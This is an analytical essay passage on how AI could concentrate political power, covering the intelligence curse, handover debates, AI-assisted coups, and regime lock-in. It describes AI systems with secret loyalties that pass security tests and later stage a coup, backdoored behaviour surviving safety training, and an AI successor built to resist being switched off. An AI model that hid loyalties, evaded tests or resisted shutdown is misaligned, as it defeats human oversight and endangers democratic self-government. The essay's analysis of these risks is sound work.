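The "resource curse" is the tendency of some resource-rich countries to be governed badly. A government funded by oil can pay its army and its allies without making its citizens productive. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that AI could have the same effect almost everywhere. In their scenario, companies stop hiring beginners and then lay off people higher up, until machines produce most of the wealth. States and companies then earn their money from AI and lose their reason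 to invest in ordinary people.

Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, 60% of it from taxes on labour, such as income tax on wages and social security contributions. (The average in rich countries is roughly half.) AI then replaces much of the workforce, and that share falls to 20%, while taxes on AI companies make up the difference.

| Source of revenue | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
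| Taxes on labour | $60 billion | $20 billion |
| Taxes on AI companies | $5 billion | $45 billion |
| Everything else | $35 billion | $35 billion |
| Total | $100 billion | $100 billion |

Suppose a country's tax revenue shifts from labour to AI companies. A training programme costs $2 billion a year and raises revenue from labour taxes by 5%. Before the shift, this increase is worth $3 billion, so the treasury gains $1 billion. After the shift, it is worth only $1 billion, so the treasury loses $1 billion. Subsidised electricity for data centres also costs $2 billion a year and raises revenue from AI companies by 5%. This increase is worth $250 million before the shift and $2.25 billion after it, so the treasury goes from losing $1.75 billion to gaining $250 million. A finance minister who considers only the budget will therefore switch from training people to subsidising data centres,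 even with no hostility towards workers.

Strikes would also put less pressure on the government. If half the workforce stops working for a year, the government loses $30 billion in labour taxes before the change and $10 billion after it. It could probably borrow $10 billion. If five AI companies pay equal shares of the $45 billion, each pays $9 billion, so one company threatening to move abroad would put almost as much financial pressure on the government as a year-long strike by half the country's workers.

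Economic growth doesn't help much. Suppose total revenue triples to $300 billion and labour taxes stay at $60 billion. Workers pay as much as before, but their share of revenue is still 20%, and half of them could withhold only a tenth of the budget.

Citizens in this example still have their votes, their courts and the ability to protest, and the government may need them as soldiers and police. Some of the $35 billion comes from taxes on what they buy, but this gives them less leverage if they live on government payments, because the treasury is then taxing money it gave them. *Gradual Disempowerment* raises a related problem with redistribution. If the state taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people escape poverty but depend on the state, which gains leverage over them. This dependence hardly justifies leaving people poor, but it is a reason to worry about who controls the payments.

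The theory's timing is very uncertain. In the original essay, *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago thought it more than 90% likely that AI able to outperform people at most economically valuable work would exist within 20 years. He expected the curse to become permanent one to five years after such systems were widely available. A government would need to change its tax system, schools and army in that time, and governments rarely act that quickly.

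### Elections, oil democracies and resistance

A government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes may still need their votes. In selectorate theory, electoral rules set the size of a democratic leader's winning coalition. A prime minister who needs ten million votes needs them whether government revenue comes from taxes on wages or from AI, and she might have more money to win them with. On this view, the training programme could continue at a loss, as public pensions do, because voters want it.

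Some countries have kept holding real elections even though their governments needed income tax less than most do. Norway is the usual example. It was already a well-established democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it remained one. Botswana has depended heavily on diamonds for decades, but in 2024 its voters removed the party that had governed since independence in 1966, and the party's leaders accepted the result.

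Researchers disagree about whether the resource curse exists. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries that depended on oil tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods in a 2011 study and found that increases in resource income did not generally make them more authoritarian. Countries that were badly governed for other reasons may have developed few industries besides oil, which could explain the pattern Ross found. If so, established democracies have less to fear from AI revenue than the comparison with oil states suggests.

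But oil doesn't replace workers in other jobs, so Norwegians still staff the ministries, courts and police. AI could replace those people and the tax revenue they provide at the same time. Norway shows that a democracy can survive when its people lose one kind of leverage, but not what happens when they lose several at once. Although money doesn't change electoral rules, a government that needs its people less has less to fear from changing them.

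Jedlička criticises the gradual disempowerment argument for a different reason. He argues that Kulveit and his co-authors include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, and that they treat people as onlookers. The Luddites broke textile machines in England in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. The people who now fear for their jobs include highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were. Jedlička also thinks a uniform, worldwide slide is unlikely because countries differ.

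This is a good argument against inevitability but a weaker reason for reassurance. Jedlička says the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and the textile mills stayed. People also resist what they notice, and a strike over layoffs is easier to imagine than a march against benefits officials reading recommendations instead of files. Jedlička also expects people whose jobs depend on AI to form a bloc that defends it, which would lead to a political fight with no obvious winner.

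### Would people accept it?

Support for using AI in place of politicians varies widely with the survey question. The Center for the Governance of Change at IE University in Spain reported in 2019 that 25% of Europeans favoured letting AI make important decisions about running their country. In 2021 it asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about reducing the number of members of parliament and giving those seats to an AI with access to citizens' data. The idea was supported by 51% of Europeans, including 66% of Spaniards, and by 75% of Chinese respondents, but 69% of British and 60% of American respondents opposed it.

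The second result may say more about what Spaniards thought of their parliament than about any wish for rule by machines, since taking away politicians' seats appeals to people who dislike politicians. Both surveys also predate ChatGPT, and neither asked whether people would accept a system they couldn't vote out. More recently, *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) described handing control to an all-powerful AI as extremely unpopular with the general public.

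Public opinion may matter less in the early stages than survey questions about AI government suggest. There was no public vote on whether tax officials should read AI summaries. People might say in surveys that they oppose handing the government over to AI, and still accept each AI tool that gets them a permit faster.

### The dispute of November 2026

The question became a public argument among AI companies in late 2026. Critics use the term "handoverism" for the belief that humanity should eventually give AI control of its future. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let an AI "choose its own direction for itself and for humanity" once people had confirmed that it was fully aligned. Teslo objects that nobody knows how to confirm this, and asks where in this process most people would get to consent.

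Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, thinks many in the industry expect a handover to AI without wanting one. He calls this the "silent consensus" and urged a Harvard audience in October to reject it. "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," he said, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

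*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills cited earlier remarks by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI, and in 2024 that AI systems might one day run laboratories and give orders to the people in them. He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman of OpenAI had said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future" and called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

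Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that gains in efficiency or security would never justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" for talking about human control while building the same kind of products. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks.

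Williams doesn't believe the denial and cites more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the denial consistent with what Amodei has said publicly for years, but thinks none of the companies has a workable alternative to a handover other than not building superintelligence. He also quotes an OpenAI employee, writing as "roon", who says it is easy to oppose a handover in principle, but that organisations end up speeding up AI and giving more of themselves to it, whatever their original goals.

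OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* calls for human institutions to "retain primacy in the direction of world affairs", which is close to Amodei's stated position. His accusation about slogans is partly fair, since a company can oppose a handover and still sell agents to ministries. But his own distinction is harder to apply in an office than in a car. Issuing one building permit is a task, whereas an agent that issues every permit in a city and decides how to interpret unclear rules is making part of the city's housing policy. The benefits agency never handed over government, but it handed over thousands of tasks, and its minister lost control of benefits as a result.

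### Whether drift refutes the argument about backers

According to the argument about backers, AI can rule only if a government or company supports it, and such backers can refuse. Drift is consistent with the first claim. People signed the UAE's framework and made Rama responsible for Diella, and people would have to cut the benefits agency's staff. The AI in these cases has no force, money or authority except what people gave it.

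Through drift, backers can bring about rule by AI without choosing it. They may choose only a contract, a hiring freeze and a faster permit, each for sensible reasons. This is mostly negligent support, although the UAE's leaders have openly announced their aim. Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. People do decide on each step, but when they take many small ones, they may not notice which one leads to rule by AI.

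The second part of the argument, that backers can refuse, also becomes less true over time. In the first year, the benefits agency can refuse by ignoring the recommendations. After the staff cut, it has to hire 90 officials to refuse, and once the experienced ones have retired, it also has to find someone to train them. The law has not changed, and a determined government could still refuse, as Australia's did with a much simpler system. But most ministers would gain little from paying for this, since the benefits would come after they had left office.

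Drift alone probably wouldn't put AI in charge either. A ministry that no longer understands its system still depends on whoever can retrain it, which may be the company that sold it. In most cases, control that officials lose over decisions would probably go to that company or to a few people near the top of the government, at least while AI systems need people to maintain them.

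## Which governments and companies could bring it about

If officials lose control to AI systems, that control would probably go to the people who run the systems. Whether those people could then rule a country depends on what else they have. The table compares four possible backers.

| Backer | What it already holds | What it lacks | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An established autocracy | An army, obedient courts, a public that cannot vote it out | In most cases, advanced AI and chips of its own | Its officers and engineers, foreign suppliers |
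| An elected head of government | Legal command of the army and police, a budget, power over companies | The right to stay in office, officers who would obey illegal orders | Courts, parliament, officers, voters, companies that refuse to help |
| The leadership of an AI company | The best models, the engineers who understand them, money | An army and legal authority | Its government, staff, investors and suppliers of compute |
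| A government and a company together | Most of what both hold | Good reasons to trust each other | Courts, parliament, officers, staff, rival companies, other states |

### Dictators and elected leaders

Dictatorships are the closest to authoritarian technocratic rule, because they are already authoritarian and only have to add the technocracy. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, estimates that 72% of the world's population lived in autocracies in 2024.

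Most dictators would have to rent AI from abroad. Rented AI is good enough for controlling their own populations, as long as the supplier's government allows it, but it is much less useful against the countries that supply it. To dominate those countries, an autocracy would have to overtake them in AI, and only China has a realistic chance of doing so.

An elected head of government also commands an army, but its officers may refuse to help him break the law. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Within three hours, 190 of its 300 members had entered the building, some by climbing the fence, and voted unanimously to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it credited the vote partly to citizens who had resisted and to soldiers and police who had carried out their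 orders half-heartedly. Robots loyal to Yoon would instead have cleared the chamber as fast as they could.

The leaders of an AI company may have the best AI in the world, but they have no soldiers, and a judge can order their arrest. To rule, they would have to gain control of an army or become so useful to a government that it did what they wanted.

### Secret loyalties and exclusive access

Davidson and colleagues think that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects are most likely to stage a coup with AI, and that they could do it even in an established democracy. Of their three risk factors, the loyal AI workforce described earlier mainly helps someone who already runs an army or a ministry, while secret loyalties and exclusive access could also help someone who doesn't.

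An AI system has a secret loyalty if it appears to serve the law and its owner but secretly advances the interests of a small group. Davidson and colleagues compare such a system to a spy, but a few compromised systems could be the source of an entire AI workforce, not just one agent. In one of their examples, military robots pass every security test and then carry out a coup once the army has deployed them. This would give a company's leaders the military force they lack, since they would only need to sell the robots to the army.

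Government officials or foreign adversaries could also plant a secret loyalty in AI systems, but Davidson and colleagues consider leaders inside AI projects the greatest risk, especially if they have already replaced their employees with AI. A chief executive could then, without any other person knowing, tell his AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him, and that generation would design the ones after it.

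Employees are a strong protection against such plots today. Suppose a plan needs 20 engineers, and each has a 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is about 12%. If the plan needs only two engineers, that chance rises to 81%. These figures assume that engineers decide independently, though in practice one resignation might encourage others. Even so, a company that automates its own research loses many of its potential whistleblowers.

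Some evidence suggests that tests can miss hidden behaviour. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained such behaviour into language models and found that standard safety training often failed to remove it. Those models were far simpler than a robot army. A real plotter could also hardly rehearse the coup, so he would be relying on the system to recognise the right moment and behave perfectly until then.

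Secret loyalties would threaten dictators too. Gunitsky retells a fable by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem about Murdas, a robot king who fears betrayal, kills his ministers and family, and extends his mechanical body throughout his capital. Once nobody is left to betray him, he falls asleep and his dreams begin to conspire against him. A dictator who replaced his officers with machines would similarly worry that whoever built them could betray him.

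Exclusive access means that only a few people in a company or government can use AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as strategy, weapons development, persuasion and cyberattacks. They could use it to increase their power until they were able to stage a coup. The danger comes from their advantage over everyone else, because the courts, the army and rival companies could uncover the plot if they had equally good AI.

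A modest lead might be enough to create such a gap. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its rivals when its AI starts to speed up its research tenfold. By the time the rivals reach the same point, the company has made five years' worth of progress at its old pace. Nobody knows whether research will speed up that much, and without any speed-up the company would still be only six months ahead.

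Companies can have good reasons to restrict access to their models. Anthropic at first gave only selected users access to its Mythos model because it was unusually good at cyberattacks. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, accepts that such risks are real but objects to this solution. He writes in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) that "a handful of private companies decide who can work at the frontier." Giving access to a hundred trusted organisations is still far from exclusive access in Davidson and colleagues' sense. The worry is that fewer organisations will get access as models become more dangerous, while the developer always keeps it.

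### Coups and democratic backsliding

Military AI is the most direct route to power. In an ordinary coup, officers have to guess what thousands of other people will do, whereas one person could control an automated force. That person might be a head of state. *AI-enabled power grabs*, from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, adds military leaders and hostile foreign governments that find a way to make the systems loyal to them. This route won't work as long as soldiers could defeat the machines. In an army with 100,000 people and 500 armed robots, the soldiers probably could, so the pace at which militaries buy such robots is an important warning sign.

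In a conventional coup, the plotters would still rely on human soldiers, but AI could help them plan and persuade. The colonel described earlier joins only if he thinks the coup has a better than 71% chance of success, so the plotters would only have to convince him that their chances were that good, even if his opinion of the president stayed the same. But the government could use AI to expose their bluff, so AI would help the plotters mainly if theirs was much better than the government's.

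In democratic backsliding, an elected leader weakens the courts, the press and the opposition step by step. The political scientist Nancy Bermeo argued in *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016) that classic coups had become rarer since the Cold War, while elected leaders who dismantle the checks on their power had become more common. Davidson and colleagues expect loyal AI in government to help with surveillance, censorship, propaganda and the targeting of opponents, and think this could eventually lead to a coup by the executive.

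Backsliding probably needs the least advanced AI of these routes. A leader who wanted to harass the opposition could have its donors audited, its charities inspected and its candidates' old tax returns reread, and existing agents could do some of that work. No officer would receive an order as clearly illegal as the one to fire on the crowd in Manila. The leader would still have to win elections for a while, but the opposition would be poorer and more frightened.

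### How likely is each route?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous post that also appeared in Forethought's newsletter, estimates how likely these routes are. It gives about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and alignment is solved.

Heads of government play a part in most of that 23%. nonplus considers two routes the likeliest: a dictatorship could overtake the democracies in AI, or a democracy's elected leader could join forces with one of the top AI companies. Routes through a company leader alone add up to about 8%, roughly a third of the total. The post attributes this low figure mainly to the strength of governments, which would probably notice a domestic company gaining too much power and could then step in.

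The numbers are partly gut estimates and partly the output of a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. nonplus says so and gives wide ranges. The model adds no information beyond what nonplus already knew, and it is mainly useful for showing which assumptions matter.

One of these assumptions is that governments will stop companies from taking power. Suppose the 8% came from a 20% chance that a company leader gets into a position to do so and tries, and a 40% chance that the government fails to stop him. If the government had an 80% chance of failing instead, the company routes would account for 16%. This is more than the 15% left for all other routes combined, so the ranking could change.

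The 23% also applies only if superintelligence arrives this century and alignment is solved. If a reader gives the first a 60% chance, and the second a 50% chance given the first, both happen in 30% of cases, and the risk from these routes is about 7%. If alignment fails, the danger is more likely to come from the AI itself.

Control of humanity's future by fewer than 25 people is also a far more extreme outcome than authoritarian technocratic rule in one country. Ten dictators each running their own country with AI would not count, and neither would 200 party officials running the world. The estimate is therefore of little use for judging less extreme outcomes, which are probably more likely.

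### The export-control order of June 2026

The order barring foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, shows how quickly the US government can cause an AI company to take its models offline. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June and covered even the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). AP had reported the shutdown by 10:36 that evening in *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

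The government feared that hostile users could get around Fable's safeguards. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who blamed the company's handling of these concerns. Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen exposed only minor, already known software flaws that other companies' models could also find, and complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. A law firm writing on Mondaq calls the order the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order creating a voluntary system for vetting new models.

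Two weeks later the Commerce Secretary allowed Anthropic to release Mythos to "certain trusted partners", more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Fortune, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns. OpenAI, meanwhile, had released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers because the government asked it to, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

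This is good evidence for nonplus's view that governments can stop companies. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion and thought the order was wrong, yet it obeyed within hours. It had a lot to lose by disobeying. Bove notes that it relied heavily on federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares to the public, which is difficult if the government might switch off its products at any time.

But it was a fairly easy test. The order restricted foreign nationals, so Anthropic's American employees could legally have kept using the models inside the company. A chief executive trying to seize power would need that internal use much more than he needed customers. The government was also acting on a danger it had heard about, and it could not have responded to a secret loyalty that nobody had found. Federal agencies could manage without Fable for a few weeks, but an agency that had dismissed its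 staff and given their work to Fable would have found it much harder to issue the order.

The order should also worry anyone who thinks a head of government is the greater danger. It shut down a product used by hundreds of millions of people, with little public explanation and no prior hearing. Afterwards, the government had access to the company's models earlier than it had before. A president could use the same power against a dangerous company or against one that refused to help him stay in office.

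### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A few months earlier, the Pentagon had wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but the company insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In a public statement on 26 February, Amodei said that such surveillance was incompatible with democratic values and that current AI was not reliable enough for such weapons. According to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*, the Pentagon and the administration argued that a private company's rules should not constrain military policy.

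The Pentagon's argument is good in a working democracy, because voters can remove a minister but not a chief executive. It is much weaker when ministers are trying to avoid being accountable to voters. A company that has always left such decisions to the government would then have no rule of its own to follow.

After the refusal, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which threatened its business with military contractors. Anthropic went to court. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. These early rulings gave the company only partial protection from the consequences of refusing.

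The Pentagon still had other AI suppliers after Anthropic's refusal. In 2025 it had signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, OpenAI announced a new agreement with the Pentagon, which it said also limited domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. If those limits are as strict as OpenAI says, Anthropic's refusal may have helped to set a standard, but outsiders can't easily check how the limits work in classified systems.

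A government that makes an improper request of several AI companies needs only one of them to agree. Suppose each of four companies independently has an 80% chance of refusing. The chance that all four refuse is 41%, so the government has a 59% chance of finding a willing supplier. The real chance may be higher, because a company that has watched the government punish a rival for refusing is less likely to refuse. Competition between AI companies protects the public from any one of them, but it also makes it easier for a government to find one that will comply.

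This matters for the argument that backers can withhold their support, because Anthropic did so publicly and to its own detriment. Its refusal gained time and publicity, but to stop the government, either the companies would have had to refuse together or a court would have had to rule against the use itself.

### A government and a company together

A president and an AI company could each supply what the other lacks. The president has soldiers and legal authority and can protect the company from regulators and rivals, while the company has the models and engineers and can make sure the systems obey the president. Their partnership would also weaken two important checks, because the government would have less reason to restrain the company and the company would have less reason to refuse to help the government.

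The partners would have good reason to fear each other, though. In 1996 a group of Russian bankers and businessmen helped Boris Yeltsin win re-election, and several of them had obtained large state companies cheaply. Seven years later, under Vladimir Putin, the authorities arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, by then the richest of them, and a state oil company eventually took over most of his business. A chief executive who helped a president seize power could expect the same treatment once the president controlled the company's engineers. The executive might protect himself by making the AI secretly loyal to him, and the president would have to consider that possibility.

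This mutual fear makes an explicit conspiracy less likely. But a president who wants useful surveillance tools and a company that wants contracts and light regulation can cooperate for years without discussing a coup. If the president later refuses to leave office, the company may depend on him too much to object.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, points out that it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority that could receive reports or impose penalties. Görgen concludes that self-regulation has become state policy. This is weak regulation, and nothing in it suggests a plan to seize power, but if a president and a company later cooperated improperly, the agreement would give no independent body a way to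 find out.

Rival companies might have the strongest motive to oppose a partnership between a president and a single company. If that company became the president's permanent supplier, the others would lose contracts and perhaps their independence. Unlike most courts and parliaments, they also have engineers who could understand what was happening. However, the president could win them over by including them in the partnership.

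### The case that companies are the nearer danger

Companies already have a great deal of political influence, whereas coups with superhuman AI are still a forecast. The historian Jill Lepore uses the term "artificial state" for the privately owned digital infrastructure that campaigns and companies use to organise and automate political discussion. She introduced the term in *The New Yorker* in 2024 and returned to it in 2026. An artificial state can arise without a conspiracy, a robot army or superintelligence. Under it, politics becomes a contest for attention, citizens become an audience for tested messages, and government comes to depend on systems that companies own.

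Rose Hadshar, one of Davidson's co-authors, described a more advanced version in an interview with 80,000 Hours. In it, Americans still vote, and the candidate who offers the best material benefits wins. People accept this because they are getting rich. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people read and believe. If elected politicians have no influence over the important decisions, voters cannot remove the people who hold power, though the system may not look authoritarian because elections continue.

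The argument is more convincing about dependence than about manipulation. Lepore also wrote a history of the Simulmatics Corporation, an American firm that sorted voters into 480 types and used a computer to advise John F. Kennedy's campaign in 1960. It promised to predict human behaviour and went bankrupt ten years later. Companies that sell political persuasion still have an interest in exaggerating its effects, and modern AI may or may not be much better at persuading people. Dependence is easier to observe, for example when a ministry can't pay benefits without a supplier's software.

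One counterargument is that these companies compete, so one that tried to dictate terms to a government could lose its customers to another. During the June dispute, Anthropic itself said that the abilities worrying the government were widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Competition gives good protection to a new customer but little to an agency that would need years to move its systems. It would stop protecting anyone if automated research put one company far ahead.

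Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are another way for a government to avoid depending on a company. A government with a good enough open model could keep its hospitals running during a dispute with its supplier, if it had the chips to run the model. But open models weaken the company's position by strengthening everyone else, including dictators who would otherwise depend on a foreign supplier.

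The most important reply is that states have police and companies don't. The June order supports this, but a state can be slow to use its advantage. The British East India Company taxed and governed millions of people in India, and by 1803 it had about 200,000 soldiers, twice as many as the British army, according to the historian William Dalrymple. Parliament began to regulate the company in 1773, when it needed a rescue from bankruptcy. But many members of Parliament owned its shares, and the British government took over its territories only in 1858, after a huge rebellion, leaving the Indians who lived there still under foreign rule.

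The company did most of its governing far from the only parliament that could restrain it. An American AI company could likewise have more power over a small country that runs its ministries on the company's models than over the United States. The US government could stop the AI company, but would have less reason to if the people affected were foreigners. The small country's citizens could not vote out the AI company or the US government. In June 2026, foreign users of Fable lost access to it because of a dispute between its developer and the US government.

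## Whether such a regime could last

People who cannot vote a regime out can sometimes outlast it. Francisco Franco ruled Spain until he died in 1975, and three years later Spaniards approved a democratic constitution. Nothing made up for the deaths and the lost decades, but the next generation could choose its own government. An AI-run regime that lasted forty years would be a similar disaster. If the regime never ended, every later generation would lose that choice too, and nobody could correct the rulers' mistakes.

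### How autocracies have ended

*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) covers 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. It defines a regime by its rules about who may lead, so a regime can survive a change of leader, as Iran's Islamic Republic survived the death of Ayatollah Khomeini. Only about 45% of leadership changes ended the regime, and fewer than a quarter led to democracy. More than half of the regimes that broke down gave way to another autocracy.

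Military regimes were the most likely to fall, with about a 13% chance in any year, compared with about 2% for monarchies. The table shows what such rates would mean if they never changed. The last two rows are hypothetical.

| Chance of falling each year | Half have fallen after | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% (military regimes) | 5 years | 1 in a million | practically none |
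| 2% (monarchies) | 34 years | 13% | 1 in 600 million |
| 0.1% | 690 years | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 6,900 years | 99% | 90% |

To last a thousand years, such a regime would need a yearly risk of falling no more than one-twentieth of a monarchy's. It would also have to remove nearly every way it could fall. Even if AI ended all risk of coups and revolts, a 2% yearly chance of losing a war would probably still end the regime within a lifetime.

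In *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018) classified the ends of more than 1,900 regimes, democracies included, since 1789. Coups were the most common cause, followed by changes directed by those in power, such as turning a monarchy into a republic. Regime endings caused by defeat in war peaked around the Napoleonic wars and the Second World War. Regimes were more likely to fall in countries that were poor or had weak economic growth, and poverty was strongly linked to popular uprisings.

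Long-serving rulers face different dangers. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) examines autocrats who had ruled for at least twenty years and were in power after the Cold War. Death in office was the most common way they left power, at 31%. Revolts removed 24% and coups only 10%. After that long, a ruler has usually purged his rivals, so his own supporters are less of a threat.

A dictator's death rarely brings down the regime. *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016) reports on a study of all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. In 87% of cases, the regime was still in power at the end of the following year. Even in regimes built around one man, the figure is about 80%, according to an interview in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023). Guinea was an exception. When President Sékou Touré died in 1984, the army seized power within days and dissolved his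 party. Dictators who die in office tend to be the secure ones, so part of this stability probably predates their deaths.

### Caplan's argument about succession

The economist Bryan Caplan nevertheless argues in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), that succession is the main weakness of totalitarian governments, the most extreme dictatorships. These governments try to remake their people as well as rule them. Joseph Stalin and Mao Zedong both held power until they died, even while their policies starved millions. Their successors then gave up much of the programme. Nikita Khrushchev released most of the Soviet Union's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping let Chinese peasants farm for themselves.

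This is compatible with the 87%. The Communist Party still governs China, so the regime survived Mao, but Mao's aims did not. Keeping the same group in power is therefore different from keeping it committed to the founder's aims, and history suggests that the second is much harder.

Caplan thinks successors lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could prevent this by shutting out the rest of the world, as North Korea does, but he argues that it would then learn less and fall behind, and its neighbours could eventually overwhelm it. North Korea complicates this argument. It has lasted since 1948, through two successions, and although it is poor, its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to attack.

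The dilemma disappears if no free country is left. Caplan's worst case is therefore a totalitarian world government, which could stagnate without falling behind anyone. He gave a 5% chance that one would emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. He put the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and at 25% if only one country remains. If these were the only two possibilities, the 5% would imply about a 20% chance of a single world state. He offered the numbers as guesses to make his reasoning easier to check.

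Better surveillance hardly matters in Caplan's account. Stalin's successors kept the country afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, and Mikhail Gorbachev, who endangered the system, was the Communist Party's general secretary. Caplan worried more about technology that could identify secret doubters inside the party, such as brain scans or genetic tests, and about drugs that could keep a dictator alive indefinitely. He mentioned AI only briefly, as a breakthrough that might let one country subjugate the rest, and doubted that any country could keep it to itself for long enough.

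He also thought that milder authoritarian governments face a much weaker version of the dilemma, because many of them give their people a decent standard of living. A technocratic regime that kept hospitals running and shops full would belong in this group, so it would have less to hide from its future leaders and might last longer.

### An AI that carries on the founder's aims

*AGI and Lock-in*, a 2022 report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, describes a more direct solution to the problem of succession. An institution run by artificial general intelligence would not need successors who shared its founder's aims, because the AI could hold those aims and act on them. The report argues that such an institution could pursue almost any set of aims for millions of years if the world's main economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. It doesn't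 predict that they will.

The argument starts from the fact that digital information can be copied exactly. Suppose a computer keeps three copies of the founder's instructions, and each copy has a 1% chance per year of becoming corrupted. Every year the computer compares them and repairs any copy that differs from the other two. The repair can fail only if at least two copies are corrupted in the same year, and the chance of that is about 0.03%. With five copies, the chance of failure is about 0.001%. Storing copies in different places also protects against fires and earthquakes.

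Preserving a founder's exact words is not enough, because circumstances change. A constitution written in 1920 doesn't mention the internet, and whoever interprets it can quietly change what it means. An AI that understood the founder's aims could apply them to new cases. If its judgment might have drifted over the centuries, the institution could consult an unaltered copy saved at the start. Many copies could also check one another's work, and they would have no careers or ambitions of their own unless their training had gone wrong.

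Copying does not protect against a flaw that all the copies share. If the founder's aims contain a mistake, or the original training went subtly wrong, the system will preserve that error along with everything else. Copying is a well-established way to store files, but nobody has tested it as a way to preserve a government's aims.

Suppose Stalin had left behind an AI that vetted every candidate for general secretary. It would presumably have rejected Gorbachev in 1985. But Khrushchev would have had good reason to switch it off in the 1950s and, as head of the party, could have ordered it. An AI that a ruler's successors can switch off does not solve the succession problem. To constrain them, it would have to be able to resist the country's rulers, and Stalin, who trusted almost nobody, would have had to live with such a machine himself.

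Fear of being removed early may put many dictators off preparing an AI successor. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz note that autocrats avoid naming even a human successor, because he might build enough support to oust them. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan handed the presidency to a chosen successor, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, in 2019 and kept real power as chairman of the Security Council. During mass protests in January 2022, Tokayev forced him out of that post. An AI heir would be safer for a dictator than Tokayev was for Nazarbayev, because it would have no faction of officers or relatives behind it. But the engineers who maintained it could still change whom it obeyed.

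### Closing the other exits

The automated officials, soldiers and police described earlier could reduce the risk of coups and revolts once they worked well enough. AI could also weaken the link between poverty and uprisings. A government that earned most of its money from data centres could buy off a discontented city in a recession, unless the recession also hit the data centres.

Reform from above is a less obvious way for such a regime to end. Many regimes ended because their leaders changed the rules, sometimes going further than they intended. If AI systems ran the ministries according to fixed instructions, a reforming leader would need their cooperation or the ability to retrain them. He would be in the same position as the minister in the benefits agency who wanted his officials to decide claims again, except that the system might have orders to refuse.

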